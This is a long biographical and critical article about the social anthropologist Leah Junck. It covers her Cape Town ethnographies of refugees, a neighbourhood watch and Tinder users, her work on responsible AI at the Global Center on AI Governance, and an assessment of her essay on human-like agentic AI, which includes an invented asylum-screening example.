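# Leah Junck: from Cape Town ethnography to research on responsible AI in Africa

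## Education and career, from Cape Town to the Global Center on AI Governance

Leah Davina Junck is a social anthropologist who studies how people take up digital technologies, including AI, and how this affects the way they relate to one another. She is Head of Research at the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG), a research organisation with roots in South Africa that works on AI policy and inequality. AI governance refers to the laws, policies and standards that governments and companies use to steer how AI is made and used. Rachel Adams, GCG's chief executive, gives Junck's title as Head of Research in the *GCG Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to February 2026. Junck is also an honorary senior lecturer in the Department of Medicine at the University of Cape Town (UCT).

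Junck came to AI fairly late in her career. She first wrote ethnographies of Cape Town, on refugees, a neighbourhood watch and users of the dating app Tinder, and the earliest AI project on her record dates from her time as a postdoctoral fellow. Several biographies still online are out of date, so the date of the evidence for each post matters as much as the job title.

### From Offenbach to a doctorate in Cape Town

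In her master's thesis, *Cultivating Suspicion*, Junck (2016) writes that she came from Offenbach, a town next to Frankfurt in Germany, and first arrived in the Cape Town suburb of Observatory in 2010, before seeing any other part of South Africa. (The suburb is unrelated to the African Observatory on Responsible AI, the project through which she later studied South African attitudes to AI.) Her first degree was a BA in African languages and literature, according to an undated University of Cape Town staff profile, *Leah Davina Junck*, which does not give the year or the awarding university.

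She also worked as a journalist in Germany, according to The Media Online's author page, *Leah Davina Junck & Rachel Adams*. The page lists Adams as the founding chief executive of GCG, which dates from 2024, but Junck as still a postdoctoral fellow at UCT, so the part about Junck was probably out of date when the page went up. Its account of her earlier jobs may well be right, but it gives no years for the journalism, and it is unclear whether she did that work before her studies in Cape Town or between them.

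Junck took three degrees in social anthropology at UCT. The first was an honours degree, which in South Africa is a further year of study between the bachelor's and the master's. Her master's followed in 2016, supervised by the anthropologist Divine Fuh, whom she credits in the acknowledgements with giving her confidence in her abilities as a researcher. The Cameroonian press Langaa published her honours and master's research as books in 2018 and 2019. She wrote her doctoral thesis, dated July 2021, under Francis Nyamnjoh.

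During part of her doctorate, Junck also did research for health policy at HEARD, a division of the University of KwaZulu-Natal that studies HIV/AIDS and the economics of health. The biography on *Leah Junck*, a page by African Books Collective, which distributes her books, describes her as both a PhD candidate at UCT and a HEARD researcher. The page has a 2023 copyright date, but the wording must be older, since by then she had held her doctorate for more than a year. According to a later biography, Allegra Lab's *Leah Junck*, her experience of journalism, policy research and work with other disciplines led her to believe that telling stories is essential to coping with rapid change.

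### What an ethnographer does

Ethnography is research in which the investigator spends long periods among the people she studies, taking part in what they do, watching and asking questions. The word also refers to the resulting book or thesis. Anthropologists call the central technique participant observation. In her doctoral thesis, *Down the Rabbit Hole*, Junck (2021) explains that she relied on it rather than on interviews alone because people tend to present a version of themselves in interviews, and she did not want to base an argument on "performed selves".

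Tinder users in the same thesis kept telling Junck that meeting people offline was better, or more organic. They regularly deleted the app, but they kept using it despite their disappointment. A questionnaire might well have recorded only the complaint, whereas an ethnographer learns to treat both the complaint and the habit as evidence, and to explain why people keep using an app they complain about.

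The training also directs attention to things so ordinary that residents rarely mention them. Junck's study of the neighbourhood watch covers patrol cars, barbed wire and phone chat groups, as well as how people use their bodies in a place they think is unsafe. She takes her approach there from the anthropologist Thomas Csordas, who treats the body as the ground of culture and starts from immediate lived experience.

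Ethnographers also treat their own reactions as material. On CaMP Anthropology, a website where scholars discuss a page of their dissertations, Junck describes how she recruited participants through a Tinder profile that stated her purpose. Far more people responded than she had expected. She felt excited and overwhelmed by the list of options, and later recognised the same pull that keeps ordinary users swiping from profile to profile. Using the app let her feel this pull herself instead of only hearing about it in interviews.

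The doctoral study had 25 participants, enough to follow how individuals live with an app and what they think of it, but far too few to establish how common any attitude is in Cape Town, let alone in the country. Junck's later work at GCG includes a national survey based on 3,095 interviews, a method better suited to measuring how common attitudes are than to following individuals' experiences in depth.

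In her doctoral thesis, Junck writes that one should be careful about crediting "the digital itself with agency". She wants researchers to study the workings behind an interface and what people in a given place do with it, advice that is not specific to dating apps.

### The fellowship and the first work on AI

Junck turned to AI as a postdoctoral research fellow at HUMA, the Institute for Humanities in Africa at UCT, where her project was on AI in medical training in Mozambique. Her fellowship was part of a theme HUMA shared with the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the ethics of care in Africa during the "fourth industrial revolution", a common term for the current wave of automation and digital technology. In these years she was also active in the International Union of Anthropological and Ethnological Sciences and the Network for Digital Humanities in Africa, and she wrote for the South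 African Young Academy of Science.

The University of Cape Town profile that supplies these details gives them in the present tense, so it doesn't show when Junck held the fellowship. The closing note to her TimesLIVE article of 14 March 2022, *Tinder use in Cape Town reveals the paradox of modern dating* (Junck, 2022), describes her as a postdoctoral research fellow at UCT. The fellowship's start and end dates are less certain.

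In 2024 GCG published *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), which lists her as one of seven authors. Authorship alone doesn't establish that she was on staff, or show when she joined GCG or became its Head of Research. She also continued to publish as an anthropologist. *Gradual Realities* (Junck, 2024) returned to the subject of Tinder in Cape Town and appeared the same year in *Ethnoscripts*, an anthropology journal of the University of Hamburg. An undated contributor page, Tech Policy Press' *Leah Junck*, describes her as a "digital anthropologist" and GCG's Head of Research, with interests in intimacy, critical digital literacy and the rights of women and children.

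### How the Observatory came to GCG

Much of Junck's AI research belongs to the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which gathers research on AI in Africa and advises and trains policymakers. "Responsible AI" is the aim of building, using and governing AI so that it respects human rights and is accountable to the people it affects. The Observatory is older than the organisation that now runs it and began at Research ICT Africa, a South African research organisation that studies digital policy. The funding programme Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) lists Research ICT Africa as the host and Rachel Adams as principal investigator on its project page, *African Observatory on Responsible AI*.

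Research ICT Africa, the host of the African Observatory on Responsible AI, lists news about it from May 2022, when it announced a network of African and Asian policymakers on responsible AI, to November 2023. Adams was then Principal Researcher at Research ICT Africa. According to an old profile at APRI, a think tank on African policy, she led the Observatory and the Global Index on Responsible AI at the same time. Diana Nyakundi, a Kenyan lawyer, also led the Observatory at Research ICT Africa, according to her staff profile.

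In early 2024 Adams and Fola Adeleke founded the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG). Its first annual review, *Annual Report 2024* (2025), presents the Observatory as a project that GCG established, which leaves out the years at Research ICT Africa. The AI4D programme's biography of its principal investigator, *Rachel Adams*, is more exact because it describes Adams and Adeleke as leading "AORAI II", the Observatory's second phase. The project therefore continued under a new host, with Adams still in charge.

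The Global Index made a similar move. It measures countries' commitment to responsible AI, with human rights as the benchmark. Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, described Adams as the index's lead while she was still at Research ICT Africa. The index won a place in a Paris Peace Forum support programme in 2022, and GCG published the first edition, covering 138 countries, in 2024.

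It is unclear whether Junck worked at Research ICT Africa while the Observatory was based there. Neither the organisation's news listing nor her biographies at UCT, The Media Online, Allegra Lab and Tech Policy Press mention a post for her there. She may have contributed to the Observatory before it moved, or she may have joined it only through GCG. The only dated post she has between her doctorate and 2024 is the fellowship at UCT.

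### Who pays for the work

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the United Kingdom's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund both the Observatory and the Global Index. USAID, the American aid agency, also funded the first edition of the index with a grant. In its 2026 report, the Global Center on AI Governance lists further funders for the organisation as a whole, including the Gates Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, the German development agency GIZ and South Africa's Department of Science, Technology and Innovation.

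The same report lists Google and Meta as partners, not funders, though both have commissioned work. Google ordered a series of projects in 2025, including a training toolkit for African data protection authorities, and paid for the first run of a short course on the economics of AI. Meta's regional policy team commissioned a report on how governments in Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye might align their approaches to AI. A Meta director responsible for privacy policy in that region also sits on GCG's advisory board.

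None of this is evidence that either company influenced a finding, but both have a commercial interest in the rules on which GCG advises, and readers of its commissioned reports should know who ordered them. Junck's survey of South African attitudes, by contrast, came out of the Observatory, which the Canadian and British bodies fund.

### Colleagues and the honorary post at UCT

GCG had a team of 13 in the year to February 2026, and Junck has written with several of its members. Adams, its chief executive, was a lead drafter of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy. In January 2026 she also became a research professor and executive director at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Adeleke, GCG's executive director, has also been an assistant professor at the Sobey School of Business at Saint Mary's University since August 2025. Samuel Segun, a senior researcher,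 led a white paper on what AI safety should mean for Africa and wrote a report on technology policy and democracy with Junck and another colleague. Imani Maliti co-wrote the report on the attitudes survey with Junck.

Junck's honorary lectureship in UCT's Department of Medicine also comes through GCG, which runs a certificate course on AI, ethics and policy in Africa with the university's Ethics Lab. The 2024 pilot lasted twelve weeks and had 20 participants, and in 2025 the partners ran a five-week version twice. According to GCG, the university recognised this teaching by giving five GCG staff, including Junck and Segun, honorary posts in a research group within the department.

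## Ethnographies of Cape Town: refugees, a neighbourhood watch and Tinder

Junck did the fieldwork for her first two ethnographies in and around Observatory, the suburb where she lived. She did the fieldwork for the third across the city centre and the northern and southern suburbs.

Much of the earlier work uses the idea of precarity. In *Fenced off*, a short article about the neighbourhood watch, Junck (2017) follows the philosopher Judith Butler in defining precarity as too little protection of a person's physical well-being by the state and other parts of society. In her master's thesis, she distinguishes it from precariousness, the dependence on other people that everyone has from birth. A homeless man in a park and a homeowner who fears burglars both depend on others, but the homeowner has far more protection. One of her main claims about Observatory is that residents eased their own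 sense of precarity in ways that left poorer people with more of it.

### Refugees who did sex work

*Like a Bridge Over Troubled Water* (2018), the book that came out of Junck's honours research, is about the daily lives of male refugees in Cape Town who did sex work. She worked through a local non-governmental organisation, the Sex Workers Education and Advocacy Taskforce (SWEAT), and ended up spending most of her time in parks in and around Observatory. Most of the men were homeless and improvised to get by. Junck summarises the study this way in her master's thesis, and her summary includes nothing about digital technology.

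Junck saw more clearly what precarity meant for these men during her next project, when she was on patrol with the neighbourhood watch. Her companion, a security manager whom she calls Richard, had been stopping people he thought suspicious. Junck recognised a man she had seen at SWEAT and started talking to distract Richard before he could confront the man. She felt she had been "working for the other side". From her experience of the watch, she thought its members would probably have found every man in her honours study suspicious.

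### The neighbourhood watch in Observatory

A robbery prompted the second study. In 2014 Junck woke from a nap on her couch to find a stranger packing her belongings into her own backpack. He threatened to kill her if she screamed, and left with her laptop, phone and bicycle. Afterwards she noticed that she moved around the suburb differently, and became curious about how fear of crime changes people's habits. In *Cultivating Suspicion* she asks how residents learn to be suspicious, how suspicion affects relations between neighbours, and who they imagine when they talk about "the suspect".

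Observatory has about 2,000 households and a reputation for being bohemian and liberal. Under apartheid it was a "grey area", where people of different official racial groups mixed despite the law. Property owners pay extra taxes for an improvement district, which hires private guards. Many residents thought the guards ineffective, and in early 2015 they revived a neighbourhood watch that had lapsed. Some new members wanted to get away from its old image as a militant group of white men.

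Junck joined the watch and told its members she was a researcher. For ten months she went on patrols, attended the monthly meetings, sometimes rode along with the police, interviewed residents informally and read the group's messages on WhatsApp, Facebook and a Google email group. (In a later article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, she rounds the fieldwork up to a year.) Her main informants were Richard, secretary Christina and organiser John, all pseudonyms.

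### How a passer-by became a suspect

In Junck's examples, an alert usually began when a resident at a window or on the way to the shop saw someone and wrote a message or took a photograph. The person in the photograph need not have been doing anything wrong. One picture in the thesis shows a man talking to a policeman and pointing down the street. A second policeman took a snapshot of him, and the man then appeared in the WhatsApp thread as another suspect.

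Members next labelled the person by race, using the code words "Bravo" for Black, "Whiskey" for White and "Charlie" for Coloured, the South African term for a population group of mixed ancestry that apartheid law treated as a separate race. Other members would have challenged openly insulting words, so they avoided these and used the code to report race without starting an argument. They usually added a few words about clothing, often a hoodie or a beanie.

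The message often lacked a reason. It might describe the man as loitering or "up to monkey business", with no account of what he had done, and some members of the watch complained about this. When Junck asked patrollers what they looked for, they mentioned people walking slowly, peering over walls or looking nervous, but mostly they described a gut feeling acquired by living in Cape Town. John meant to organise a patrol to teach newcomers what to look for, but had not yet done so.

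The description then spread as the same pictures and stories appeared on WhatsApp and Facebook, in emails and in conversation. Junck argues that through this repetition members built up a shared image of the suspect as a poor, dark-skinned man. The alerts also had direct effects, because the police and the private guards read the main WhatsApp group. According to the thesis, someone could spend a night in jail because of his looks and manner, without proof that he had broken the law.

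In one case a member reported a Black man roaming the streets. Others said he had been seen peering into houses, and the group decided that he was "up to something". The editor of the local newspaper explained that he had hired the young man, who came from Mozambique, to deliver the paper, and vouched for his sober habits. The group dropped the alert because someone with standing in it happened to know the man. A delivery worker without such an acquaintance could not have answered the accusation, because he would not have seen it.

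On Junck's first patrol, in June 2015, Richard picked out a man in red sneakers as the suspect in a theft. The others had only a description and Richard's word, but they stopped chatting, sped up and followed the man. Junck was surprised to feel a rush of excitement and was eager to follow him too.

Not everyone who fitted the picture got this treatment. Members regularly complained about Eugene, an elderly homeless man with schizophrenia who left a mess on people's porches and swore at them. But they knew his name and diagnosis, and when he fell ill, they filled the same WhatsApp groups with worried messages. Sipho, a private guard, travelled in every day from Khayelitsha, a poor township, to walk residents home at night. He told Junck that he did not usually watch out for white people, since most criminals were black. Junck points out that he could become a suspect himself once he took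 off his uniform.

### Couch patrolling

The watch had roughly 140 members, and only about one in ten went out on patrol. The rest kept an eye on the street from home or while running errands, and followed the chat groups. Christina called this "couch patrolling" and meant it as an insult. A local librarian replied that people did many things for the good of the suburb, and that their efforts shouldn't be dismissed because they didn't patrol. Besides the main groups, John estimated that there were between 35 and 50 WhatsApp groups for single streets, which non-members could join.

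Junck explains the groups' appeal with another phrase from Butler, "caring at a distance". Members could choose when to read about a neighbour's burglary and how much to feel about it, and they could mute the group, as Junck did after three months. Pictures made it harder to keep that distance, because she sometimes recognised the face. People who lived alone or disliked meetings also found company in the groups, and a promise that somebody would come if they called for help.

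Junck takes seriously the comfort that the groups gave people, but she objects to how it came about. Members disagreed, often fiercely, about homelessness, race and policing, and in *Fenced off* she argues that retelling the same crime stories gave them a reason to stick together anyway. Their debates were sincere but did little to change whom the patrols followed.

The evidence has two gaps. Junck had the members' phone numbers and email addresses but thought it wrong to use them to question people who had chosen not to patrol, so her account of why they stayed at home rests largely on their messages and on what more active members said about them. She also took residents' awareness of crime, "real or manufactured", as her starting point and did not set out to measure crime itself, so the study cannot show whether the alerts prevented any burglaries. A reader who thinks they did could accept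 most of her description and still judge the watch more kindly than she does.

### Sorting people on Tinder

After studying neighbours who were wary of strangers, Junck turned to Tinder users for her doctorate. In *Down the Rabbit Hole* she asks how people in Cape Town use the app to form intimate relationships and what the experience is like for them. She argues that researchers studying relationships in Africa have concentrated on outside forces such as kinship, violence and disease, and have written little about feeling and the senses.

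Junck found 18 of her 25 participants through a research profile she had set up on Tinder and the other seven, all women, through personal introductions. According to the thesis, 17 participants were men and eight were women, which does not match the 2024 article's description of almost as many women as men. Most had been to university, all were broadly middle class, and 20 were White South Africans. Junck usually met them for two or three hours at a café or restaurant they chose, and saw most of them repeatedly. She recorded and coded the first interview with each person. Later interviews were less structured and sometimes took place on a walk or at the participant's home.

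Signing up to Tinder takes minutes. Users enter their gender, the gender they are looking for, an age range and a maximum distance, and add a few photographs and perhaps a line or two about themselves. The app shows them one profile at a time, and they swipe right to accept it or left to reject it. If two people accept each other, they have a "match" and can exchange messages. Matching was meant to spare people unwanted approaches and open rejection.

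The user does only part of the sorting, because Tinder decides the order in which profiles appear and does not disclose how. Users can also buy some advantages. Junck paid R727.51 for six months of Tinder Gold, which let her see who had already accepted her. Location matters too. Her research profile had collected more than 1,000 likes in about two months in Cape Town, and the number roughly doubled when she opened the app on a visit to Germany. Acquaintances told her that a change of location pushes a profile up the list, although she thought the denser population and the novelty of a research profile had also helped.

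When two people match on Tinder, they know little more than that each liked the other's pictures. They find out what the other wants slowly, in messages on the app, then on WhatsApp, then face to face. One participant, Emily, compared meeting people offline to a shop with everything neatly laid out, and Tinder to a shop where all the clothes hang on a single rail and the customer has to go through them all. Phoebe disliked how calculating she had become. She ruled people out over details, such as their education, that would not have bothered her if she had met them another way.

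But some of what made the app frustrating also made it useful. Tom could talk to ten people at once and did not mind when one stopped replying, whereas the same thing at a party could ruin his night. Junck found that participants treated Tinder as not quite real, which protected them from rejection but made it harder to take a good encounter seriously. As a remedy, she proposes in the thesis that people stop expecting a person or a relationship to be complete. She takes the idea from her supervisor, Francis Nyamnjoh, who regards incompleteness as the normal human condition, not a defect.

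### Gradual realities

In her 2024 article, Junck examines why Tinder users repeatedly delete the app and download it again. She uses the anthropologist Katrien Pype's notion of a "technology contract", the terms on which people accept a technology into their lives. These terms depend on the technology's design and on how people talk about it and use it, and they remain open to negotiation. Junck suggests that Tinder users renegotiate them with each new download, using what they learned the last time. She uses the term "gradual realities" to mean that a connection becomes real over time, through repeated attempts, and not at the moment of the match.

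Sylvester, who was 52 and described himself as Coloured, began with a list of requirements. He wanted a Catholic woman who had never married, had no children, was modest, supported herself and was preferably young enough to have children. Some months later he had dropped the list and stopped thinking of every meeting as a date. He spent an evening with a woman from Malawi, shared his first kiss in years and found that he enjoyed holding her hand in public. He told Junck that he had never expected to go out with a Black woman, let alone a foreigner. Yet when he began seeing a Zimbabwean woman who worked as a live-in domestic helper, he lowered his voice when he mentioned her job. Junck concludes that he had stretched his ideas about whom he could be close to without fundamentally changing them.

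Sophia's experiment in dating people unlike herself went badly. She invited home a man from a poorer, mostly Coloured area. He became fixated on whether her two male housemates were a couple, and she was relieved when he left. Soon afterwards she began a relationship with someone she had known at university.

Junck uses such stories to argue against the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who argued that modern love has become "liquid", with bonds that people form and dissolve too easily. She concedes that some of her material seems to support him, such as Phoebe's remark that people behave like "arseholes" when they date. But Junck points out that her participants went over their experiences carefully and tried to learn from them, which to her does not look like indifference to other people. However, many of them had matched with her because they hoped for advice on making meaningful connections.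 People who use Tinder casually and think little about it had less reason to volunteer. Her interviews are good evidence that some users are as thoughtful as she says, but they aren't enough to tell whether Bauman is right about the rest.

### Losing access to the app

About three months into the fieldwork, when she had met around 15 participants, Tinder banned her. She exchanged 14 emails with its support staff but never learned the reason. She lost her research profile, her first conversations with participants and the long list of people who had shown interest.

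Before the ban, Junck had more than 2,000 possible participants on her screen. She writes in the thesis that she had begun to collect people "like a zombie", always hoping for a better sample. The ban led her to spend more time with the people she already knew, take more careful notes and find new participants through introductions, which brought in more women. She also noticed that she missed the movement of swiping, although she needed no more matches.

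The Tinder research also made her uneasy about consent. Everyone she interviewed had agreed to take part, but she had looked through the profiles of many people who had not, and she could not know how they felt about finding a researcher among their possible dates. In the 2024 article she adds that material isn't acceptable to use in research just because it is easy to see. She also criticises Tinder, arguing that the idea of dating as a private matter helps such companies avoid explaining how they regulate their platforms.

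### What the method can and cannot show

On sample size, Junck says the Tinder study was "never meant to be a representative study". She calls her findings partial truths, tied to a place and a time. She mostly keeps to those limits, but in the article for The Conversation she writes that "Charlie" was by far the most common racial code in the watch's alerts, without giving figures.

The media scholar Tanja Bosch surveyed South African Tinder users online and found that the main attraction was meeting people they would not otherwise meet. Junck heard much the same in her interviews. Bosch's survey gives Junck's finding some support, but less than it might, because 62% of Bosch's respondents were White too, while White people make up 9.1% of South Africa's population by the figure Junck cites.

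At a conference in 2019, another anthropologist objected strongly to a woman recruiting participants on a dating app. Junck accepts that romantic interest may have led some people to her profile. She turned away anyone who sent flirtatious messages, and reports that the rest had ordinary reasons for taking part, such as loneliness, curiosity or the wish to talk. She admits that her own interest in people sometimes affected whom she picked from the list. Readers can use these admissions to look for bias in her selection, although the admissions do not remove it.

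A researcher who knows people over a long period can learn things that a single interview would miss. Johana, a doctoral student, told Junck that she had never been nervous before a Tinder date. Her housemate Athena, sitting at the same kitchen table, remembered Johana ringing her in a panic before the first one and nearly cancelling it. Johana did not remember this. Junck got a better answer because she was with both women, and afterwards she wondered how much she had tidied up her own memories of dating.

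Taking part in the Observatory watch also changed Junck. She had kept quiet in its chat groups to avoid influencing them. On the last day of 2015, someone robbed her housemate of a handbag with the house keys in it. Junck was angry that the police had not opened a case, and she posted an alert. Posting it made her feel better. She told herself at the time that it would help others, though in her thesis she calls that debatable. Her main informants were the patrollers, and she writes much more about the relief of sending an alert than about the experience of being described in one.

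## AI in medical training and the argument about human-like machines

After studying dating apps, Junck began her first research on AI as a fellow at HUMA, where she set out to study its use in medical training in Mozambique. Other members of the programme looked at cancer diagnosis in Morocco, telemedicine apps in Rwanda and Lutheran hospitals in Madagascar. HUMA launched the programme with an online workshop on 9 March 2021 (HUMA, 2021). One of the programme's questions is how new technologies are changing the work and training of health professionals. Junck's project fits that question, although HUMA's list of projects does not include her project.

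She does not appear on the programme of HUMA's *Introductory Workshop* either, but several people important to her career do. HUMA's director, Divine Fuh, who supervised her master's thesis, introduced the theme, and Francis Nyamnjoh, her doctoral supervisor, gave closing remarks. Rachel Adams, then at the Human Sciences Research Council, South Africa's public social science research body, spoke on whether AI can be decolonised. Adams, who later became Junck's chief executive at GCG, was therefore working on the same questions with the same people about three years before GCG existed.

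Little of the Mozambique study seems to have been published. The abstract of Junck's June 2022 conference paper, *Burlesque crossroad visions*, sets out an argument but names no hospital or medical school, describes no method and reports no findings. None of the publications that the Global Center on AI Governance lists for her in 2025 and early 2026 is about Mozambique.

In the abstract, Junck objects to how people talk about AI in the health systems of formerly colonised countries. They portray such a country as standing at a historical crossroads, with AI as the "solution". She calls these portrayals burlesque because they caricature development much as colonial accounts did, and she argues that they distract from how people understand AI and how that understanding affects their dealings with one another. Her Tinder research had raised a similar question about how people form relationships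 amid powerful stories of progress. To make her case, she would need to show how Mozambican students or doctors understand AI, but in the abstract she says only that their understanding may be more nuanced.

Junck is the sixth of 13 authors on one study with data on health workers, though from other countries. In *Spotlighting healthcare frontline workers´ perceptions on artificial intelligence across the globe*, Lima, Trocoli-couto and colleagues (2025) reanalysed pilot projects that the Gates Foundation had supported in 2023. Nine evaluators read 617 responses from 191 health workers who had tried generative AI tools, and classed them as sceptical, practical or enthusiastic. Of the responses that received a rating, about three quarters were enthusiastic and 3% were sceptical.

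The health workers' comments are more mixed than the scores. In Malawi, users liked a disease surveillance tool but complained that it "answers like a politician". In Brazil, a model that summarised patients' records misread the abbreviation for "medication according to prescription" as the name of a brain disease. The responses came from the projects' own surveys and interviews, and people may judge a new tool more favourably than they would after a year's use. A three-point scale also captures little of the nuance that Junck had found missing from public debate.

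### The argument of "Almost Human?"

Junck set out her own view of AI most fully in *Almost Human? The Quiet Politics of Frontier AI*, an essay that the Global Center on AI Governance published on its website on 13 November 2025. She moves freely between its points, but in order the argument runs:

1. Agentic AI takes the human being as its benchmark.
2. That benchmark is not fixed, because societies grant people humanity, and with it the standing to act for themselves, by degrees.
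3. People credit machines with human qualities but do not hold them to human standards of explanation.
4. Treating machines as "close enough" to human therefore entrenches old exclusions and blurs responsibility.

Agentic AI refers to systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. Junck's examples include trading programs, warehouse robots, driverless cars, and assistants that coordinate a patient's care, fill in for a therapist or simulate a dead relative. Their promoters present them as collaborators that act on a person's behalf, whereas older software mostly acted only when instructed. She argues that anyone who designs a system to imitate, work with or replace people assumes that "human" is a category stable enough to copy.

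This does not follow for all of her examples. A dishwasher replaces a person at the sink without any model of what a person is. Designers can build a warehouse robot with a description of boxes, shelves and obstacles, without a view on humanity. Even when engineers compare a system with people, they often mean only that it should do some task as well as a skilled worker. The essay does not address this objection, and its argument would be stronger without the examples of robots and trading programs.

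Her claim is more convincing for tasks that consist of responding to people, which she calls "inherently social" processes. Developers who build a substitute therapist, or a system that ranks people by need, have to decide what counts as distress or need. They often base this on records of how people judged such things in the past. The system can then reproduce past assumptions about whose distress is believable, even if nobody on the project discussed what a human being is.

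### Conviviality and degrees of humanity

Junck uses Nyamnjoh's idea of conviviality to show that the category is unstable. Nyamnjoh uses the word for the way people, being incomplete, live by depending on one another. He develops the idea in *Drinking from the Cosmic Gourd* (2017) through the work of the Nigerian novelist Amos Tutuola. One of Tutuola's characters is a "complete gentleman", so handsome that a young woman follows him home from the market. On the way he returns his hired body parts to their owners, until only a skull remains. Nyamnjoh thinks everyone depends on borrowing in much the same way.

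Junck takes from him the idea that people's well-being depends on learning to live different lives alongside one another. This means improvising, putting up with ambiguity and being changed by one another, and the process is never quite complete.

But mutual dependence alone doesn't explain how some people could be less human than others, so Junck adds that how people are able to live depends on whether others recognize their needs as worth attending to. Her first example is refugees whom the state has neither accepted nor expelled. They can do little about their own needs until an authority agrees that those needs are legitimate. She concludes that a society which grants people less humanity also allows them less agency, or room to act and decide for themselves.

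With sex workers, the process is harder to see. Junck writes that some people condemn violence against them, but the violence rarely leads to much protest or consequence because many have absorbed the assumption that these lives matter less. The victims then become less visible and find it harder to claim their rights. For her honours degree, Junck had studied men who were both refugees and sex workers, though she doesn't mention them in the essay. She also points to public rituals of degradation, such as stripping a soldier of his uniform, and to slavery, in which owners renamed and branded people.

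A defender of human rights might object that Junck concedes too much when she writes that being human is "a matter of degrees". A refugee can protest against bad treatment because she is as human as the official handling her case. If humanity came in degrees, the official could reply that she was less human and so was owed less. GCG's own Global Index rests on human rights, which belong to everyone equally.

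The essay supports an answer, though Junck does not spell it out. She usually writes about the humanity that others "ascribe" to a person, and she describes slavery as the denial of a human status, which makes sense only if the enslaved person was entitled to that status. On this reading, people have equal worth even though others treat them as human to different degrees. This also fits her argument about AI, since records of past decisions show how people were treated, regardless of how they deserved to be treated.

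She notes that the law largely excludes children and people with mental disabilities from practices that define justice and worth, because others think them less capable as agents. But some of these limits protect the people concerned, and a person can lose some agency without being seen as less human, as when a ten-year-old is not allowed to sign a loan agreement.

Nyamnjoh is also more relaxed about technology than the essay might suggest. He counts magical charms and mobile phones among the things incomplete people use to extend themselves. On that view, an AI agent that helped a refugee draft an appeal could serve conviviality. Junck writes mainly about systems that take over decisions about people, and says little about what someone of low standing might gain from having their own agent.

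### Machines that do not have to explain themselves

Junck writes that people connect action with intention, and intention with accountability. They hold someone liable because they believe the person understood what they were doing and could have chosen otherwise. Those who describe a machine as sensing or empathetic give it some of a person's standing, but they don't expect it to explain its reasons to the people affected. Junck describes AI as "designed to serve and not to owe", whereas human institutions must at least pretend to be attentive.

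Junck thinks the usual response to a system's unjust results makes this worse. People tend to call such a result data bias or an algorithmic error and look for a technical fix. They then say little about the social judgement behind the result, and that judgement can become part of the system unnoticed.

Her claim about explanation is too sweeping as a description of the law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions that rest solely on automated profiling. If an organisation makes such a decision in connection with a contract and does not grant what the person asked for, it must explain enough of the underlying logic for that person to respond. Junck mentions no such laws, and the only legal point she makes is that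 policymakers are cautious about compensation for harm.

A narrower version of her claim still holds. Both laws mainly target decisions that a machine makes alone, so a department can have an official sign each decision and argue that the rules no longer apply. Another difficulty is that language models can write a plausible reason for almost any decision, whether or not that reason affected the result.

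### An illustration: screening an asylum claim

The following example is invented, because Junck does not work through a case. A government uses an AI agent to screen asylum claims. The agent reads the interview transcripts, looks up conditions in each claimant's country, compares the claimant's statements and recommends which claims officials should refuse quickly. Its developers trained it on past files and test it by measuring how often it agrees with experienced officers.

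One woman says in her first interview that she fled because of threats. In her second interview she adds that she had sold sex and that policemen were among the men who threatened her. The agent marks the addition as an inconsistency and recommends refusal.

The agent is measured against experienced officers. If past officers tended to disbelieve people who disclosed such things late, the agent has learned to do the same. The woman may have kept quiet because she feared what the official would think of her, but in the transcripts her silence looks much like a lie. The refusal letter cites inconsistent statements but doesn't include how heavily the late disclosure counted or what would have been a good enough reason for it.

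The official who signed the letter had many files to clear, and the agent's advice had usually been sound. If the woman complains, he can blame the recommendation, his department can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame the past decisions. Junck's worry about "close enough" applies here. The agent does well on its test, but nobody has had to sit across from the woman and decide whether to believe her.

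Courts need not accept such excuses. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger complained to a Canadian tribunal that the airline's chatbot had misinformed him about fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. Junck has reason to worry that human-like machines tempt organisations to disown what they do, but existing law was enough in this simple case. A woman facing deportation is much less likely to bring such a case than a passenger who wants a refund.

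### Officials who exclude people without machines

A human officer might well have refused the same woman, perhaps with less thought. Junck's argument allows for this, since it starts from exclusion by human beings. She objects that people tend to treat prejudice in software as a fault for engineers to fix, whereas they can recognise the same prejudice in an official as a judgement and argue with it. Handing over the work also lets officials drift away from what she calls the "difficult everyday labour of ethical relationality", roughly the effort of dealing decently with the person in front of them.

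She gives no evidence that decisions get worse as a result. They could get better or worse, for reasons the essay does not raise. The government in the example could instruct its agent to ask every claimant why she had not mentioned something earlier. It could also test the agent on pairs of files that differ only in when the disclosure came, which would be far harder to do with several hundred officers. But officers differ, so a claimant refused by a harsh one may meet a kinder one on appeal, whereas a single system can repeat the same mistake in every file.

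The essay also does not recommend a rule or a test. Junck asks people to reconsider what they mean by justice before they decide which work is important enough to keep for themselves. She thinks this matters especially in Africa, where access to technology is unequal, infrastructure is often fragile and researchers know little about how people relate to these tools. However, she describes no African system in use, so the claim has no case to support it.

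When Junck wrote the essay, she was cautious about what agents could do, referring to their "perceived capacity" to plan and learn. But her main point also applies to capable agents. A department has more reason to hand whole files to a more capable agent, and an agent that does well on one kind of task may still be far from "close enough" on another.

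## The survey of South African attitudes to AI and the joint reports

In her November 2025 essay, Junck wrote that researchers know little about how people in Africa relate to AI. By then she had led a study of that question in South Africa. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) reports what South Africans know about AI, what they expect of it and whom they trust to use it. The Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), which carried out the interviews, lists seven authors, with Junck first. Three of them, Roberts, Ayodele and Plantinga, are from the HSRC. GCG's annual report credits the text to Junck and Maliti alone, and Adams writes there that Junck led the research.

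### How the survey worked

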